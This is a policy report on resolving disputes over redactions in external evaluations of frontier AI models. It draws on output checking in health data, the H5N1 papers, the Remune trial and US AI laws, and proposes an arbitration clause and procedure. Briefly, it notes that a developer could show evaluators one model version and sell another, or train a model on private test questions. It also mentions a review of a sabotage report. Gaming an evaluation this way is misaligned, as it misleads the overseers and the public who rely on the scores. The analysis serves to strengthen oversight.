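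The project's supporters want human checkers to make the final decisions, and SACRO's *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk* (2023) presents the tool as a first look. It also recommends that environments monitor how often both people and software make mistakes. This monitoring would fill a gap, because OpenSAFELY's published figures measure speed but not how many harmless results the checkers refused or how many risky ones they missed.

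### Who employs the checkers

Most of OpenSAFELY's checkers work for its operator, the Bennett Institute. The core team consists of a dozen people from the institute, according to *The Opensafely Output Checking Service* (Bennett Institute, 2023), and some researchers at Bristol University and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine have also trained as checkers. All of them use the platform for their own research, so they understand the work they check, but they may be checking a colleague's work.

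The checkers are not fully independent of the data owner. NHS England commissions their employer, and OpenSAFELY's *Contributorship and content guidance* lists NHS England among the funders that researchers should acknowledge. The separation is still greater than in AI evaluation today, because the checkers do not report to an NHS manager.

Other environments separate the roles less. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs the Secure Research Service, which holds its own data and that of other government departments. ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance* describes how the ONS clears the results. The ONS is therefore owner, operator and checker for its own data. It is separate from the departments that own the other data, but they keep some influence. ONS policy requires the data owner's agreement before researchers get access, and the Department for Education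 (DfE) has its own disclosure policy for results based on its data.

Genomics England, which holds a national library of genetic data, also runs its own checks. Under its *How we process your application to import and export data*, staff settle the simpler requests and refer others to a six-person committee, where two members must approve. Genomics England also reviews researchers' publications. The manager of Eurostat's research centre in Luxembourg decides whether to release a result.

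Some institutions let researchers check their own outputs. In 2020 the European Central Bank did this and asked its researchers to accept permanent responsibility for any harm, even if accidental. An AI developer could offer an evaluator the same terms, without an arbiter, but few nonprofits could afford the damages if a trade secret leaked.

Using separate staff to check outputs also achieves less if the data owner writes the rules. OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Outputs Policy* applies NHS England's limits on which results may be released. Researchers may not release results that could identify a patient, a doctor, a GP practice, a network of practices or a local authority. The checkers must therefore refuse a table that compares named practices, even if nobody could recognise a patient in it. There may be good reasons for this, since the platform depends on GPs' support. But it means that a checker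 with no interest in the conclusions can still enforce a rule that blocks some unwelcome ones. An arbiter of AI evaluation disputes would have the same problem if it applied a contract that let the developer remove "any non-public information".

### The second gate at OpenSAFELY

When the checkers release a table, the researcher may share it in confidence with collaborators but needs further approval to publish it. Under OpenSAFELY's March 2026 *Publication of results policy*, two members of the Bennett Institute first comment on the nearly finished paper. The project's leader must consider their comments but doesn't have to change anything. The paper then goes to the Department of Health and Social Care, which decides whether the researchers may publish it.

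The policy does not list the grounds on which the department may refuse. OpenSAFELY's *The Clinical DATAPAST Function* gives a better idea of what such approval involves, though it describes an earlier version in which NHS England made the decision. NHS England mainly considered whether the researchers had done what they said they would do in their application. Clinical advisers commented on the quality of the work and on whether the data supported the conclusions, but their comments were only advisory. OpenSAFELY planned to publish the completed review forms whatever NHS England decided.

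This arrangement lets people with an interest in the conclusions dispute them without controlling the output check. Publishing the forms would also let readers see what the advisers objected to. But NHS England kept the final decision and could judge how to act on "contentious" material, such as findings that affect patient safety. A study of poor care could embarrass the health service, so the body approving the study may have a stake in it.

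In OpenSAFELY, someone other than the data owner checks results before they leave the computer, but government still makes the final decision on publication. Anthropic's right to approve reports by new evaluation firms is comparable to that government power. An arbiter for AI evaluations modeled only on the output checkers would leave such a right in place.

### Pressure, caution and appeals

The 2024 guide by Green and colleagues draws on a retreat attended by 20 people from 15 organisations and mostly reports practitioners' experience. The practitioners described researchers who put unreasonable pressure on checking teams and cited publishers' deadlines as a reason to hurry or skip checks. Data owners caused different problems. Some government departments were sensitive about results or comments on their own activities, and treated the output check as a chance to review the quality of the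 research.

The guide recommends finding out whether a data owner wants to check confidentiality, appropriate use of the data or "concerning findings". The owner's review should be advisory if possible, with an agreed deadline. If the owner insists on a right to refuse because it has secret knowledge of the risks, the guide suggests training the checkers in that knowledge. If the owner does have a right of refusal, the operator probably cannot override it.

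Checkers also have their own reasons to be too careful. The Eurostat study found that statistical offices are stricter than the risk justifies, partly because someone could mistake a harmless figure for a breach and use it to attack the office. Green and colleagues warn that individual checkers may also be more protective than necessary, and that managers will find this hard to detect. Working for a separate organisation does not remove the incentive, because the owner will complain if a checker releases a secret, but hardly anyone will notice if the checker withholds a harmless table. An arbiter of AI evaluation findings would probably lean toward redaction for the same reason, even if the developer had no influence over it.

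Practice varies between environments. OpenSAFELY hides counts of seven or fewer, whereas UK LLC, which combines data from many long-running population studies, hides any count below ten. UK LLC's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* explains that its data owners have different thresholds and that it chose one to satisfy them all. This is fair to the owners, but it means the most cautious one sets the rule for everyone's data. An arbiter serving several AI developers could likewise end up applying the strictest company's standard to all of them if it tried to respect each company's idea of what is sensitive.

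Waiting times differ even more than thresholds. OpenSAFELY aims to respond within five working days and Genomics England within seven. The *Researcher Output Checking Procedures* (2026) of Northern Ireland's Honest Broker Service allow up to 20 for most final results. Green and colleagues advise against setting a generous limit just in case, because response times tend to lengthen to match it. They suggest that the service reply by a short deadline, even if only to say that a difficult case needs longer.

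A researcher who disagrees with a refusal may have no one independent to appeal to. HDR UK's guidance requires operators to provide an appeals process, but it does not require anyone outside the operator to hear the appeal, so a researcher could end up appealing to the checkers' own managers. At OpenSAFELY, the checkers must explain a refusal and, where appropriate, suggest how to fix the result, and the researcher can then resubmit it. OpenSAFELY's review guide and outputs policy do not mention an appeal to anyone else. Researchers who repeatedly submit results that break the rules may lose access to the platform.

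This seems tolerable for a table of patient counts, because the researcher can usually combine two age groups and keep the finding. It would be a poor model for AI disputes, because an evaluator who cannot publish a key piece of evidence may have no substitute for it and already worries about losing access.

### Judging the disclosure and ignoring the conclusion

An output checker considers only whether a result discloses protected information, not whether its conclusion is welcome. This is the principle most worth borrowing. Green and colleagues recommend that checkers not assess statistical quality either. A checker who spots a mistake can point it out, but the researcher decides what to publish.

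Not every environment has kept to this. *Output Review Process v2.0* (Testa, Postlethwaite and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure of ICODA, an international alliance for Covid-19 data, whose reviewers could also examine the scientific integrity of results. Combining the two questions may catch some bad research, but it also gives a reviewer who dislikes a conclusion a respectable reason to withhold it. Evaluators fear that AI developers would use a review in the same way.

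An arbiter could test its own neutrality by imagining the opposite finding. If a chart of training compute would help competitors when it shows fast progress, a similar chart showing slow progress probably would too. A developer that objected only to the embarrassing chart would have to explain why.

Output checkers also avoid being influenced by a paper's conclusions by not reading them. Green and colleagues advise checking the statistics and enough context to understand them, instead of whole papers. An AI arbiter could do the same when deciding whether a passage is sensitive, but it would need to know what the report concludes to decide whether a redaction is material. Different people could answer the two questions, so that whoever judged a passage's sensitivity would not know which side it helped.

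Some of OpenSAFELY's practices would also transfer easily. An arbiter for AI evaluation findings could have two people read a passage independently, require a written reason for every removal, and release the harmless parts of a document without waiting for the rest. It could also suggest rewording. Rounding a number removes sensitive detail while keeping the finding, and a report on an AI model can often give a range for the same purpose.

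### Trade secrets have no threshold

OpenSAFELY's checkers are fast because they can usually apply a numerical threshold. The threshold is seven patients, so a group of six is too small to publish but a group of eight is not. Nobody has agreed a comparable number for trade secrets, or for how much detail about a flaw in a safeguard would help an attacker. The threshold of seven is a convention, and developers and evaluators could agree some of their own, such as rounding all figures for computing power. That would help with charts and tables, but most disputed passages will be harder to measure.

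AI evaluation reports are also largely prose. Even in secure research environments, checkers have little guidance on interview transcripts and other qualitative material, and Green and colleagues advise environments that hold such data to be prepared to write their own. Machine-learning models are also difficult to check because they can contain information about the people whose records they were trained on. Specialists broadly agree on which models are definitely safe or unsafe, but most models fall in between, and their safety depends on how people will use them. Disputes over AI findings will probably be closer to these cases than to a table of heart patients, so an arbiter is unlikely to settle them in 30 minutes.

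Health research also has an advantage over AI evaluation, because protecting privacy usually does little harm to the research. A count based on many patients is both more reliable and less likely to identify anyone. The exceptions are findings about a whole group. If a study shows that nobody in a former mining town earns more than €20,000, the result is important because it is true of everyone there, but that also means it reveals something about each of them. METR's missing evidence about Anthropic is closer to this exception, since what made it informative probably also made it useful to competitors.

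Another reason the checkers can be independent is that they don't need the data owner to tell them which results are dangerous to release. They can learn from a course how a small count might identify a patient. But an arbiter judging whether a training method would help a rival would have to know what the rival already does, and the people who know most about that are employed by the developers.

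## Choosing the arbiter's powers and their legal basis

An arbiter could have one of four degrees of power over a disputed passage. It could advise the developer and leave the decision to it, or mediate and leave the decision to both sides. It could also make rulings that bind the developer, either under a contract the developer had signed or under a law. Each kind of power has a precedent in another field. In most of these precedents, the outcome depended heavily on who could publish, or prevent publication, during the dispute.

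### Advice: the bird flu papers

In late 2011 a US advisory board considered whether two papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus were too dangerous to publish. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each mutated the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which are often used as stand-ins for humans. Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

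The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on research that someone could misuse. In December it recommended that both papers leave out the details others would need to repeat the work. The board judged that the possible harm outweighed the benefits of the research, according to *The NSABB Recommendations*, a commentary on the decision. It had no power to block publication. But the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both studies, agreed with the advice, and both journals held the papers back, CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports.

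The board reversed its advice within four months. At a meeting on 29 and 30 March 2012, it reviewed new versions of the papers and voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. NSABB (2012) explained that the revised papers did not seem to contain anything that would immediately enable misuse, and that knowing the specific mutations might help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The members also had information they had lacked in December, which NIH says included clarifications in the papers, further advice from flu experts, unpublished data on the spread of the disease and relevant security information. A World Health Organization panel had already backed full publication in February, according to MDedge.

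In April, NIH's director, Francis Collins, announced that publication could go ahead (Medical Xpress, 2012). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The advice had the effect of an order. The journals and researchers could have ignored it, but the journals would have had to answer for any misuse, and the researchers depended on NIH for money. Advice to withhold a finding about an AI model would probably be just as effective, because an evaluator that published against a neutral arbiter's warning would look reckless. Advice to publish would be easier to ignore, because a developer that kept the passage out would only look secretive.

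An arbiter that could only give advice would still be useful. If a neutral reader of METR's November evidence had said publicly that the bottleneck analysis contained nothing a competitor could use, Anthropic would have found its general justification much harder to defend. Developers are also more likely to accept an arbiter that advises than one that makes binding decisions.

The board's reversal in March 2012 is a reason to let any arbiter reconsider a decision to withhold. Much of what changed the board's mind was new, so carelessness in December doesn't fully explain the reversal. An arbiter can't undo a decision to publish in the same way, because nobody can take the information back.

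The 12 to 6 vote also suggests that expertise does not produce agreement. If the government had asked one randomly chosen member to rule on Fouchier's paper, it would have had a one in three chance of getting the minority's answer. A developer or evaluator bound by such a ruling would have good reason to want more than one person to make it.

### Mediation: researchers' access to platform data

The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to data from the largest online platforms and search engines so that they can study the risks these services create. A national regulator sends the platform a request on the researchers' behalf. The platform can ask the regulator to change the request, for example because handing over the data would expose trade secrets.

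If the platform dislikes the regulator's answer, it has five working days to ask for mediation under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025). The platform and the regulator then have 20 working days to agree on a mediator and begin, and the mediation can last up to 40 more. The platform pays for all of it. The regulator can decline to take part, and it decides whether to invite the researchers, who cannot ask for mediation themselves. If the talks fail, the regulator's decision stands.

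These rules have applied only since October 2025, so their design is more informative than their results. A platform has a reason to compromise because it will otherwise have to accept a decision it dislikes. If mediation between Anthropic and METR failed, no such decision would follow. Mediation would work better if an arbitrator could rule when it failed, or if the default rule favoured publication.

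It would also have to be faster. The three time limits add up to 65 working days, or 13 weeks, which is too long for quarterly reports. But a platform that only wants to delay can't count on getting all 13 weeks, because the regulator can refuse to join, either side can end the talks, and the mediator can stop them if someone is not acting in good faith.

The regulation handles commercial secrets sensibly. The Commission says commercial considerations should not automatically justify refusing researchers data, but may justify changing how they get it, for example by adding security requirements. A mediator could look for similar compromises over a disputed passage, such as showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence.

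The comparison is limited because European researchers and platforms argue over access to data before the research begins. The researchers must promise in advance to publish their results free of charge. A mediator in an AI dispute would step in after the research is done, when both sides know the finding and how embarrassing it might be.

### Contract: the Remune trial

In 1996 researchers began a trial of Remune, a therapeutic vaccine that its maker, the Immune Response Corporation, hoped would strengthen the immune systems of people with HIV. James Kahn of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) led the study, which enrolled 2,527 patients. UCSF (2000) announced that Remune had no effect on the progress of the disease.

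The company wanted the paper to include an analysis of 250 of the patients. It said this analysis showed that Remune reduced the amount of virus in the blood and improved the immune response. The researchers wrote that the differences from a placebo in these patients were not significant, according to BioCentury's *Immune Response, University of California infectious diseases news*. The company also argued that nobody should publish until all the trial's investigators had reviewed and agreed on a manuscript. It told CBS News that Kahn had needed its approval and had broken a confidentiality agreement. Kahn said publication was critical because patients in other studies were still taking Remune.

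The company tried to stop Kahn and his colleagues from submitting the paper, and then began binding arbitration against Kahn and the university, asking for $7 million to $10 million in damages. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* published the results anyway, on 1 November 2000. The company's shares fell 23% that day, which cut its market value by $39.4 million, according to BioCentury's *Immune Response falls on arbitration news*. The company had announced the arbitration the day before, so the fall might have been a reaction to the dispute, the paper or both.

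The arbitrators couldn't unpublish the paper, however they ruled on the claim. The company had a contract and a forum for disputes, but no arbitrator ready to rule before the journal went to press. A quick ruling before publication would have served both sides better. The company would have had a hearing while it could still affect the paper, and if the researchers had won, they could have published without facing a claim for millions of dollars.

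Kahn could publish because the researchers already had data and a journal that wanted the paper. An embedded evaluator may not have the data. If METR's staff can read certain evidence only on Anthropic's computers, a contractual right to publish it is of little use once Anthropic closes their accounts.

The size of the claim matters too. The University of California could afford to fight over $10 million, but a small evaluator might remove the passage as soon as it heard from the developer's lawyers. Wiggin and Dana's *Disputes with Investigators over Publication of Clinical Trial Data* (2001) says the company claimed that the researchers had violated their confidentiality obligations. An arbitrator deciding that claim would mainly look at what the researchers had promised. Kahn's argument that patients needed to know would count for much less unless the contract made it relevant.

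### Treaty: a commission that has apparently never had a case

A legally binding ruling doesn't need the loser's consent, which is why ISCAP can overrule the CIA. International law has a body that exists solely to settle disputes over confidential information, but it is much weaker than ISCAP.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets international inspectors into chemical plants, where they may see commercial secrets. The member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sends the inspectors, therefore set up a Confidentiality Commission in 1997. Its 20 members, four from each of five regions, serve in a personal capacity. A government can bring a dispute with another government or with the OPCW itself to the commission.

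Under the OPCW's *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2013, revised 2022), the Commission first offers mediation. If that fails, it can investigate the facts or, if both sides agree, appoint a panel to propose a settlement. Both routes end in recommendations. A panel of five can impose a decision only if both sides have agreed to arbitration. A treaty created the Commission, but its strongest power depends on consent, much as a private arbitrator's does.

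The OPCW's Confidentiality Commission has apparently never used any of these powers. In 2016 the OPCW said that nobody had yet asked the Commission to resolve a dispute. In May 2024 the deputy director-general, Odette Melono, told the Commission's members that they were well equipped to act "if called upon", at the start of a meeting where they were due to practise on an invented case (Melono (2024), in *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*). The documents listed on the OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission* page include procedures and early meeting reports but no rulings.

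The inspectors may have kept their secrets, or governments may have settled their complaints quietly or hesitated to bring cases that would draw attention to what had leaked. We can't tell from the Commission's record which explanation is right. The Commission is also set up for a somewhat different problem. A government that complains to it has to describe a breach of confidentiality and assess the actual or potential damage, whereas an AI arbiter would decide whether to disclose something still secret.

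Still, the Commission shows that a firm legal basis may not bring in cases. There are so few AI developers, and complainants are so reluctant to come forward, that a permanent court of 20 might have only practice cases in its first decade. Practice would be useful, though, because an AI arbiter's first real case is likely to be urgent.

### Who decides on redactions under current AI laws

Legislators could give an arbiter power over developers that would never agree to one. So far, they have let the developers make the redactions.

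California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that build the most advanced models to publish reports on new models, and the largest of these companies to also publish a safety framework. A company may redact these documents where "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the removed text for five years. The redaction clause, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), does not provide for anyone to review the redactions.

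New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, permits redactions on the same grounds, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Another firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), likewise describes a duty to explain redactions where possible. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the Act also creates a rulemaking office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office might be able to set up a review of redactions, but nobody has tested whether its power extends that far.

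Illinois's SB 315 is the most surprising of the three because it lets the developer edit what its regulator reads. The independent auditors it requires from 2028 will be entitled to see unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer then redacts the auditor's report before sending it to the state. If the attorney general or the state's emergency management agency asks for the report, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* grants access "with redactions". The Act also exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so legislators evidently expected the state might sometimes obtain one.

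The Act doesn't give the auditor a right to comment publicly on the redactions, and it lets the developer impose confidentiality requirements. METR may have more freedom to object under its voluntary agreement with Anthropic than a compulsory auditor will have in Illinois.

Developers can use the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show they are complying with the AI Act. Those that sign it give the EU's AI Office their full safety frameworks and model reports, except where national security law forbids it. The public gets at most a summary, and the developer may remove sensitive commercial information and details whose publication would weaken its safeguards. An EU official can therefore compare the two versions, but the code doesn't make anyone responsible for restoring what was removed.

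| Law or code | In force | Who redacts the published version | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | The developer | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | The developer | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | The developer, including the auditor's report | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
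| EU code of practice | Voluntary since 2025 | The developer | None under the code; AI Act fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists the state penalties. The state laws allow only "necessary" redactions, so a developer might break the law by removing too much, and a court would have to decide whether it had. In Illinois, though, only the attorney general can bring such a case. An evaluator that thought a redaction unjustified would have to persuade the attorney general to sue, and the attorney general might have seen only the redacted version.

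These laws also cover documents that developers publish to comply with them, but not a report that METR publishes itself. They would therefore not have limited what Anthropic could remove in November.

SB 53 offers a less obvious way to bind a developer. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, and it must comply with that framework. If it promised in the framework to follow an arbiter's rulings, ignoring one would arguably break state law as well as a contract. The developer could withdraw the promise, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. No court has considered whether the law covers such a promise. A $1 million fine is also small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, the law's threshold for a large developer. Still, the attorney general would have a reason to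 investigate, and the approach needs no new legislation.

A legislature could go further by adding a reviewer to the redaction rules already in these laws. But a government may not be neutral, since governments buy AI systems as well as regulate them.

### What an arbitration clause would have to contain

Until a law does more, an arbiter can bind a developer only through a contract. A standard arbitration clause would leave a broad redaction right intact, so a useful one would need to change the right itself. In plain words, it might read as follows:

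1. The arbiter reviews any redaction that either side says is material. It decides whether the public may see the passage, and does not decide whether the passage is correct.
2. The developer may remove a passage only if publishing it would cause a kind of harm listed in this agreement. For commercial harm, the developer must also show that the harm outweighs what readers would lose.
3. The arbiter decides which kind of harm is at stake, whatever label the developer has used.
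4. The developer must show the arbiter the whole passage and enough context to judge it. The developer must also preserve a sealed copy of the evidence until the case is over.
5. The evaluator holds back the disputed passage while the arbiter is deciding, but may publish everything else.
6. The arbiter rules by a fixed date. If it misses the date, the default rule in this agreement decides what happens to the passage.
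7. A ruling overrides every confidentiality promise between the two sides. If the arbiter clears a passage, the evaluator may publish it without asking again.
8. The clause still applies to completed work if the developer ends the assessment early.
9. The evaluator may always say that a dispute took place and how it ended, and may always report a danger to a public authority.
10. Neither side owes the other more than an agreed maximum in damages, unless it deliberately publishes something the arbiter has found dangerous.

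Developers would probably object most to the second point, since it lets an outsider decide that the public's interest is worth a commercial loss. They could reasonably ask for a narrower test, in which the arbiter checks only whether a passage contains a trade secret. That would catch some mislabelled redactions, but perhaps not many. US law generally treats information as a trade secret if it has value because competitors don't know it and the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A great deal of what an embedded evaluator reads would qualify, including much of the evidence METR found most informative.

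The third point matters if the developer accepts binding rulings on commercial secrets but only advice on security, which seems a fair compromise for a first agreement. If the developer could also decide which redactions count as security measures, it would have an incentive to label more and more of them that way.

Without the eighth point, a developer could avoid an unwelcome ruling by cancelling the assessment. Under that point, the developer could still cancel, but could not withdraw findings that were already finished.

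The ninth point covers a gap in the law. Illinois protects employees who report serious dangers to the authorities only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An embedded evaluator works for another organisation, so this protection may not apply. An evaluator who discovers an urgent danger should not have to wait for an arbiter before telling a regulator.

The clause would bind only those who sign it. If a passage contains a customer's data or a chip supplier's secrets, the arbiter could rule that the developer has no good reason of its own to object, but could not override the customer's or supplier's rights. The developer should therefore have to identify any such third party early, so that the evaluator can rewrite the passage.

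### If one side disobeys

The developer may still refuse to let the evaluator publish a passage that the arbiter has cleared. If the evaluator has the text, the seventh point lets it publish without the developer's help, and the developer would have to persuade a court to stop it. This is the best remedy because it works at once and requires almost nothing from the evaluator.

The evaluator is in a worse position if the evidence exists only on the developer's computers, because it would have to ask a court to enforce the ruling. Courts in the United States and Britain usually do this without rehearing the case, and refuse only on limited grounds, such as a biased arbitrator or a ruling on something outside the agreement. A developer that defied the court's order could face penalties for contempt. But even a simple case can take months, and the developer might argue that publication would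 be so dangerous that enforcing the ruling would violate public policy. The sealed copy would at least keep the evidence from disappearing in the meantime.

Money is a poor remedy for the evaluator, because a nonprofit that can't publish a chart loses little income and most of the harm falls on readers. The contract could set a large fixed payment for disobeying the arbiter, but a court might refuse to enforce a sum far greater than any real loss. Requiring the developer to publish the arbiter's ruling alongside its own reasons for rejecting it would be more useful.

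The developer might obey the arbiter and then never invite the evaluator back. A court is very unlikely to force a company to keep outsiders in its offices once the contract has ended. Even if the law required it to undergo assessments, the developer could choose a different evaluator.

If an evaluator published a passage that the arbiter had told it to withhold, no remedy could restore the secret. The developer could ask for a court order to stop publication if it learned of the plan in time, and could claim damages afterwards. It might also sue under trade secret law. The evaluator would probably lose access to every other developer as well, which would hurt an organisation such as METR more than most damages awards.

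The main argument for the cap in the tenth point is that unlimited damages would add little deterrence, because the prospect of losing access already gives evaluators a strong reason to obey. Unlimited damages would also discourage careful evaluators from publishing anything a developer might dispute, including passages no arbiter had ruled on. A developer could reply that a leaked training method might cost it far more than the cap. That is a fair objection, but no nonprofit could pay for a loss that large.

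### Limits that no private arbiter can remove

The arbiter's ruling settles what the developer and the evaluator owe each other. It doesn't protect either of them from the government.

Classified information is the clearest limit on an arbiter's power to release findings. If a developer works with an intelligence agency and an evaluator comes across the agency's secrets, only the government can clear them for release. The problem can arise even without a government contract, because US law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone produces it, even in a private company. An evaluator testing whether a model could help build such a weapon might therefore produce a result that neither the developer nor the arbiter has the authority to release.

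Export controls can also apply to knowledge. Although the US board had recommended publishing Fouchier's revised paper, the Dutch government required him to obtain an export licence before sending it to *Science*. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. An AI arbiter could face a similar problem before it ruled, because under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even within the United States. An international panel might therefore need a licence to read the disputed passage.

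Securities law limits both secrecy and disclosure. With Anthropic's share sale approaching, a passage in METR's November report about the speed of the company's research might have mattered to investors. Anyone who traded on it before its release, including the arbiter, could have been guilty of insider dealing. An arbiter can't excuse a company from telling investors something they are legally entitled to know. If the arbiter clears a passage that could move the share price, the company may also have to give all investors the information at the same time.

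Antitrust law is the biggest constraint on how developers set up an arbiter together. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built the case from public statements and press reports, without internal documents. The plaintiffs treat the companies' discussion of whether they needed an antitrust exemption as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating.

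The lawsuit concerns the pace of development and contains only allegations, but a joint arbiter could attract similar claims. If competing developers agreed on what evaluators may reveal about their models, a plaintiff could accuse them of conspiring to keep useful information from customers. One company could also learn about another's computing power or plans through the arbiter.

Developers can reduce these risks by each signing a separate contract with an independent body that writes its own rules after public consultation. No developer would see another's cases, and the body would publish its rulings without the disputed details. Joint technical standards bodies have long operated under comparable safeguards, so cooperation between competitors isn't unlawful in itself. But a developer's lawyers will probably want advice from the competition authorities first, and a company that dislikes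 the idea of an arbiter could use antitrust law as an excuse to delay.

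## Running a case from objection to published ruling

Once a developer has agreed to accept an arbiter's rulings, the arbiter must still rule before the report goes out of date. No organisation has yet run a procedure for doing this with AI evaluation findings, so the one below combines terms that researchers have proposed for embedded assessments with practices used by the US classification panel and by output checkers. Its time limits are untested suggestions.

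The procedure is designed for a panel of three and a limit of 20 working days from when the developer files its objections. Factual corrections come before the objections, as in the audits Brundage and colleagues propose. Finishing them first makes it harder for a developer to present a disagreement about accuracy as a need for secrecy.

| Working day | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer | Files all its objections, passage by passage |
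| 4 | Evaluator | Answers each objection |
| 6 | Both sides and the panel | The two sides settle what they can, the panel sorts the rest by type of harm, and the evaluator may publish everything undisputed |
| 7–18 | Panel | Reads the disputed passages and rules on each |
| 19 | Both sides | Check the draft rulings for leaks |
| 20 | Panel | Issues the rulings and a public summary |

### What each side files

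Each objection covers one passage. The developer picks a category of harm from the contract's list, explains how publication would cause that harm, and proposes substitute wording. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a similar rule for disputes over access, in which a company that objects to a request for information should propose an alternative and an arbitrator decides whether the alternative is good enough. Requiring an alternative suits redactions too, because a developer that has to write a replacement sentence will notice how much of the original it can keep.

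A developer's reason for objecting should be specific enough for someone to check. For example, an expert can check the claim that a chart would show a competitor how the company divides its chips between two stages of training, but not the claim that the chart is "commercially sensitive". If an objection lacks a checkable reason, it goes back to the developer once, and the developer has a day to revise it. If it still lacks a checkable reason, the objection fails.

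In its answer, the evaluator names the conclusion that the passage supports and explains what readers could not judge without the passage. It can accept the developer's wording, offer its own or insist on the original. Many disagreements may end at this stage. According to METR, the number of issues it raised fell from 23 to 12 while it was writing its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, partly because Anthropic dealt with some of them. Those issues were criticisms of Anthropic's reasoning, not disputes over redactions, so the figures are only a rough guide.

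Evaluators also need to keep some information private. If a developer sees the questions in a private test, it can train a model on them, and the model's score will then mean very little. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe a "mutual privacy problem", in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. The panel should therefore accept some material from the evaluator that the developer does not see, such as the test questions behind a disputed score.

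### Reading the passages on the developer's premises

The panel reads the passages on site and takes no copies away. Kalkar and colleagues would give a dispute-resolution body only the parts of the record relevant to its case. That is a sensible starting point, as long as the panel can ask for more context when a passage makes no sense on its own.

Charnock and colleagues list security measures for embedded evaluators that would also work for a panel, including time-limited sessions and logs of everything a visitor opens. The logs should go to a security officer with no part in the dispute, because a developer that can see which pages a panel member reread for an hour can guess which objections are likely to fail. The panel's notes can stay on site in a sealed store that neither side may open.

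If a developer refuses to show the panel a passage or its context, the panel should treat the objection as unproven. Otherwise, the developer could win by withholding the strongest evidence against its objection.

### Four tests for each passage

The developer must first identify a specific harm to the panel by stating who would learn what and what they could then do. Bucknall and colleagues give several reasons why a company might want secrecy, and not all of them deserve protection. A company might hide its training data to protect itself from copyright claims, or stay vague about a model's version so that it can show evaluators one version and sell another. The panel should reject objections of this kind, because the only harm is that somebody might hold the company to account.

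The panel next checks whether the information is already public. If the developer or an earlier evaluation has published it, the passage can be published. Leaks are harder to judge. A leaked figure may be wrong, and an evaluator with inside access who published it would be confirming it, so the panel should treat it as public only if confirmation would add little.

If the harm is real and the information is still secret, the panel looks for narrower wording. Suppose readers need to know that two tests used the same version of a model, but the version's real name would reveal how the company had modified it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary label, which lets readers see that the versions match without revealing the modifications to competitors.

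The last test is how important the passage is to the report's conclusions. This test applies only to passages that would do some harm and can't be reworded without loss. A developer shouldn't be able to remove a harmless passage just because readers could manage without it.

The evaluator is a poor judge of how much the disputed passage matters because it has already read it. The panel could instead give the redacted report to a technically trained reader who has signed the same confidentiality terms. This reader rates how well the evidence supports each conclusion, then reads the disputed passage and rates each conclusion again. If the ratings hardly change, the passage is probably not material. One person's ratings are weak evidence, but they take a few hours to get and don't rely on either side's claims.

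### How likely must harm be before the panel withholds?

When a passage is important, risky and impossible to reword safely, the panel has to compare two possible mistakes. Let p be the chance that releasing the passage does harm. Let H be the loss from wrongly releasing it, minus whatever readers would gain from it, and let V be the loss from withholding it when it would have been harmless.

The expected cost of release is p × H. The expected cost of withholding is (1 − p) × V. The panel should withhold when release has the higher expected cost:

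p × H > (1 − p) × V

p × H + p × V > V

p > V / (V + H)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of V to H, so the panel can use any unit as long as it uses the same one for both.

The first example is a dangerous technical detail: a report gives the exact steps that made a model produce usable instructions for a more infectious virus. Readers gain little from the steps, since they already know from the report that the safeguard failed, so the panel sets V at 1. Misuse could kill many people, so the panel sets H at 500. The threshold is 1/501, or about 0.2%. Even if the panel sees only a 2% chance of misuse, it should withhold the steps.

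Developers could easily exploit such a low threshold. Almost anyone can imagine a route to disaster that has a one-in-500 chance of happening, so a developer could win every case by describing a bad enough disaster. The test of specific harm therefore has to come first, and an expert should find the route credible before the panel does any arithmetic.

The answer is less certain for a commercial figure. Suppose a report states what share of a developer's computing power goes to automated research, and one of the report's conclusions depends on that figure. Both sides agree that V is 20 and that there is a 40% chance a competitor could use the figure. The evaluator puts H at 10, which makes the threshold 20/30, or 67%, so the figure should be published. The developer puts H at 60, which makes the threshold 20/80, or 25%, so the figure should stay secret.

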